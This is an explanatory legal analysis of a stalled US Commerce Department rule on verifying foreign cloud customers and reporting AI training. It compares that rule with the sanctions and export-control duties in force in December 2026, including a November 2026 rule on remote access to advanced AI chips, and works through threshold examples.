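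Requiring reports on AI training has even less legal support, because the 2021 order does not mention AI. At most, the Secretary might use a special measure to require reports about customers in a particular country or about a named person. That would need evidence of malicious cyber activity, so it could not replace a general duty to report large training runs.

The Department listed both the 2021 order and Biden's 2023 order as legal authority in its spring 2024 agenda entry, though the proposed authority citation names only the first of the two. Omitting the 2023 order does not give the Department another source for powers that only that order delegated. The citation also names an older order on technology supply chains, but that order concerns technology from foreign adversaries, so it is a poor basis for requiring reports on customers in France or Kenya.

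### Why the rule stalled

According to the Department's agenda entry, the delay in 2024 occurred because officials were still assessing comments. The possible explanations for the later delay are inferences from the timing and the Department's other decisions.

The December 2024 target was probably too ambitious. The Department had needed more than two years to turn its advance notice into a proposal, and the proposal drew far more comments than the notice had. The Department then had about eight months to assess them, resolve the contradictions in the draft and complete a White House review. The revocation cannot explain the missed deadline, because the 2023 order was still in force at the time.

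The revocation probably mattered after January 2025, because the Department could no longer issue the rule as drafted, and separating the two AI-related duties from the rest would take work. However, losing the 2023 order did not by itself remove every related rule from the agenda. In September 2025, the Department's agenda still listed another AI rule at the final rule stage. That rule would require American developers to report on advanced models and computing clusters. The Department had also proposed it to carry out the 2023 order, but had separate authority for it under the Defense Production Act.

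The revocation also does not explain why the Department set aside the identity checks, which came from Trump's own order. The administration's general policy against new regulation is a plausible reason. Executive Order 14192, signed on 31 January 2025, required agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one. The cloud industry's opposition may also have influenced officials, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

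### What the Department could do next

The Department could finalize the parts of the rule that an executive order still authorizes, publish a new proposal, withdraw the rule or leave it pending.

To finalize the rule in part, the Department would need to:

1. remove the AI reports and everything that depends on them, and decide whether to defend the reseller duty
2. reply to the significant comments
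3. update its cost estimate and its analysis of the effects on small firms
4. get White House approval for the rule and for its paperwork requirements
5. publish the final rule with a starting date.

The cloud rule would also need new section numbers. In July 2024, the Department moved the existing supply chain rules from Part 7 to Part 791 of the same title. It later used subpart D of Part 791 for a rule on connected cars, so the cloud rule would have to go somewhere else.

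The Department could probably drop the AI reports without another comment period. Courts allow a final rule to differ from the proposal if it is a "logical outgrowth" of it, meaning that interested people could have anticipated the change. Commenters had suggested separating the AI reports from the identity checks, and they could foresee the Department removing a duty they opposed. The Department could probably also let customers use restricted accounts during verification, because it had asked about that in the preamble.

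Requiring every provider to run an abuse deterrence program would be a riskier change. The Department proposed such programs as a voluntary way to earn an exemption, so a small host might not have known it needed to object. Publishing a new proposal would be safer for the Department.

The age of the evidence is another reason to seek more comments. The comment period closed in April 2024, and the Department's high estimate of the number of firms relied on 2020 data. A provider could argue in court that the Department had ignored later changes in the industry or in attackers' methods. A short additional comment period on these points would reduce that risk without restarting the process.

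According to the Congressional Research Service, Executive Order 14192 bars agencies from issuing a rule missing from the latest regulatory agenda unless the law requires the rule. The budget director can approve exceptions, and the order exempts regulations concerning national security functions. The Department would have a good argument for that exemption, since the cloud rule rests on emergency powers over foreign cyber threats. It could also avoid the dispute by listing the rule in the next agenda.

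A completely new proposal would take longer but would let the Department correct conflicts between the preamble and the rule text. The Department could also build the rule around detecting abuse, as many in the industry wanted. To include a general duty to report AI training under IEEPA, it would first need a new delegation from the President. It would also need to define which models count, preferably using a measure that providers can see.

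Withdrawing the proposed rule would be the simplest way to end the uncertainty. The Department could publish a short notice with its reasons, without taking comments first. Withdrawal would probably not violate the 2021 order, which required the Secretary to propose regulations but set no deadline for finishing them. The Secretary would still have the delegated powers, so a later Secretary could propose a new rule.

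The Department can leave the rule pending without taking any action, because a proposed rule has no expiry date. Supporters of the identity checks would have little chance of forcing the Department to finish the rule. Courts can compel an agency to take a specific action that the law requires, but IEEPA does not require the checks, and executive orders normally state that they create no rights enforceable in court. But the longer the Department waits, the more of its evidence it will have to replace before it can issue a final rule.

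## Finding which US duties apply in its absence

While the cloud rule remains unfinished, a US provider has no general federal duty to verify its foreign customers' identities, require foreign resellers to do so, or report AI training. It must still refuse customers under US sanctions. Since 19 November 2026, it may also need an export license to supply large amounts of AI computing power from a data center abroad to a company headquartered in China.

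The table compares the proposed rule's main functions with the measures in force in December 2026.

| Function of the proposed rule | Does another measure perform it? | What a provider must do now |
|---|---|---|
| Identify foreign customers | Partly | Avoid sanctioned customers, and investigate who owns the companies that rent large amounts of AI computing power abroad |
| Oversee foreign resellers | Partly | Find out whether a reseller passes that computing power on to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries |
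| Report AI training | Not at all | File no routine reports, although some training may require a license |
| Bar certain users | Wholly for persons under full sanctions, partly for countries | Refuse sanctioned persons and most business with embargoed places |

### Sanctions

OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, bans dealings with persons on its main list and with any company in which listed persons together own at least 50 percent. It also enforces broad embargoes on Cuba, Iran, North Korea and some Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine, with exceptions for certain internet services. A provider that holds a listed customer's property, such as a prepaid balance, must freeze it and report it within ten business days.

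A provider can face a civil penalty even if it did not know that a customer was on a US sanctions list. Providers therefore have a strong reason to compare customers' names and locations with the lists, but OFAC does not prescribe an identity check.

### The November 2026 rule on AI chips

The newest duty comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is already binding because it is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. It uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI, following a recent executive order.

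The rule requires a license to export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them between or within foreign countries, if the person doing so knows they will go into a data center that supplies a "significant" volume of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The Bureau will decide license applications case by case.

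Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy the chips without a license could rent the same chips in a third country. The Bureau concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that the export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position without abandoning it, because it regulates where chips go and how data centers use them rather than renting itself.

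Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The accelerator in the earlier training examples performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. At 16-bit precision, that is 16,000 units, so 750 such accelerators reach the threshold.

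This cluster is much smaller than the 100,000 accelerators needed to meet the 2023 order's interim test for AI training reports. At the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier, 750 accelerators would take more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Splitting the work between sites would not necessarily avoid the license requirement. Morrison Foerster says the threshold applies across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads as a single system. It is less clear whether a provider must add up the computing it supplies to different customers. The Bureau writes of supplying "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural and suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves those companies. A provider with ten Chinese customers renting 100 accelerators each would be safer counting all 1,000.

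The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or social media site shows its users. A provider that relies on this exception has to know what its customer is running. Knowing this was also one of the industry's main difficulties with the proposed training reports.

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. These reports are a condition of the exemption, not a general duty to disclose customers' training runs.

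### Checking customers and meeting the deadlines

The Bureau requires data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether persons in Macau or the arms-embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. It describes this as part of complying with the new license requirement. The due diligence requirement therefore gives a small web host with no advanced chips no reason to start verifying its customers' identities.

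The license requirement depends on "knowledge", the export control standard that the Department of Commerce borrowed for the 2024 proposal. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a case in which the Bureau alleged that Cadence Design Systems had "reason to know" that a customer was an alias of a Chinese military university under export restrictions. Cadence faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million. The case concerned chip-design products, but a cloud provider that ignored similar warning signs could not safely plead ignorance either.

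Another export rule extends restrictions on listed companies to firms they own by 50 percent or more. The Bureau had paused that rule until 10 November 2026. Unless the Bureau has extended the pause, a provider that ships equipment abroad must also trace ownership from that date to comply with the rule.

The November chip rule has three main dates:

- On 19 November 2026 it took effect.
- On 19 January 2027 the comment period closes.
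- By 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, data centers that were already supplying significant computing power to the covered companies before publication must have a license to continue.

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that the 90 days apply to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, but the Bureau's own text applies them to data centers with existing services. A company making a new sale covered by the rule needs a license now, although Morrison Foerster notes a conditional 30-day allowance for some shipments already on their way.

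A data center with existing Chinese customers should apply well before February, because the Bureau requires it to have the license, not just an application, by the deadline. If it doesn't, it may "face future export restrictions". It also should not assume that its past service was lawful. Morrison Foerster writes that the Bureau made significant but contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments.

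### How the chip rule differs from the 2024 proposal

The 2024 proposal would have applied to every foreign customer's cloud account, however little the customer rented. The chip rule covers advanced chips and depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Brazilian who rents a $5 server would have had to prove her identity under the proposal, but the chip rule does not affect her. The proposal would have treated a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary like any other foreign customer, whereas its treatment under the chip rule depends on its Chinese parent.

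The two rules also cover different sellers. The proposal would have applied to US persons that sell IaaS. The chip rule can apply to a Malaysian company that owns its data center and has no American parent, because the chips remain under American export controls. If that company starts supplying a Chinese customer above the threshold, it needs a license for the change of use, even if it bought the chips years earlier.

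These differences follow from the rules' purposes. The proposal mainly targeted attackers who rent ordinary servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the chip rule as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing export restrictions. An attacker who scans networks from one cheap server needs no advanced chips, so the chip rule does almost nothing about the problem that led to the 2021 order.

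### Resellers and AI training

The chip rule covers indirect as well as direct access to computing power. Suppose the Dutch reseller in the earlier examples rents 1,000 accelerators from an American provider's data center in Malaysia and supplies them all to a Chinese company. The provider needs to know that the Chinese company is using them, because the arrangement exceeds the threshold. It does not need to know who rents the reseller's ordinary web servers, and it has no duty to make the reseller run an identification program.

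In January 2026, a second export measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), changed how officials review license applications for some advanced chips. Its conditions for exports to China require the company receiving the chips to have "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorized remote use. This requirement resembles the proposed reseller duty but covers only chips exported under these licenses.

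No measure in force replaces the proposed general duty to report foreign customers' AI training. The closest is the Bureau's policy statement of 13 May 2025. It warned that a company may need a license if it knows that someone will use advanced chips to train an AI model for a party headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning covers American companies' services as well as chip shipments, so it can apply even when the chips are in the United States.

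The statement explained existing controls and did not create a reporting duty. A provider that learns of such a project has to stop and determine whether it needs a license. A provider does not have to tell the Department that a customer is training an ordinary commercial model, however large the model is.

### Remote-access bills in Congress

The main bill on this subject, the Remote Access Security Act, would expressly allow the Department to control foreign persons' use of restricted American technology over a network. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026. It creates no duties for providers unless it becomes law, and it will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Providers should check its status in the Senate before then.

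Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), but the bill would still make a difference. The Bureau can amend its own rule much more easily than Congress can repeal a law. A statute about remote access could also cover chips that never leave the United States.

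### A French and a Chinese customer in Virginia and Malaysia

Suppose a French company and a Chinese company each want to rent 2,000 accelerators to train a commercial language model. The provider is headquartered in the United States and owns a data center in Virginia and another in Malaysia. At 16,000 units per accelerator, each cluster scores 32,000,000, well above the chip rule's threshold. Neither customer is under sanctions or works for the military.

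| Customer and location | Under the 2024 proposal | Under the law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| French company, Virginia | Verify identity; report the training if the model is covered | Check sanctions; no license or training report |
| Chinese company, Virginia | The same | Check sanctions and signs of military use; apparently no license |
| French company, Malaysia | The same | Check sanctions, headquarters and ownership; no license for the French company's access |
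| Chinese company, Malaysia | The same | Get a license before supplying the cluster |

The proposal would have treated all four rentals alike, because both customers are foreign and an American company owns the machines in both places. Under current law, only the Chinese company's rental in Malaysia clearly needs a license.

The result for the Chinese company in Virginia is less certain. The Bureau writes that the chip rule covers data centers "wherever located", which could include Virginia. But the license requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and installing chips in Virginia for use there is normally none of these. The Bureau also says the restriction applies to "overseas data centers". The Chinese company can therefore probably rent in Virginia without a license, as long as the provider has no reason to suspect a military or weapons purpose.

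This is an odd outcome for a rule meant to limit Chinese companies' access to AI computing power, since the customer could train the same model in either place. American officials can investigate a data center in Virginia more easily, but they would receive no routine report of the training.

In Malaysia, the provider would also have to consider export rules for the chips. The exemption for American companies would let it send them to its own data center without a license if the exporter met the reporting requirements, but would not let it rent them to the Chinese company. If it had installed the 2,000 accelerators for the French company and later wanted to rent them to the Chinese company instead, it would need a license for the change.

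If the Chinese company rented only 700 accelerators in Malaysia, its cluster would score 11,200,000, just below the threshold, and the provider would not need a license. But if the company also rented 700 in a linked data center in Indonesia, the total would be 22,400,000, and the provider would need one.
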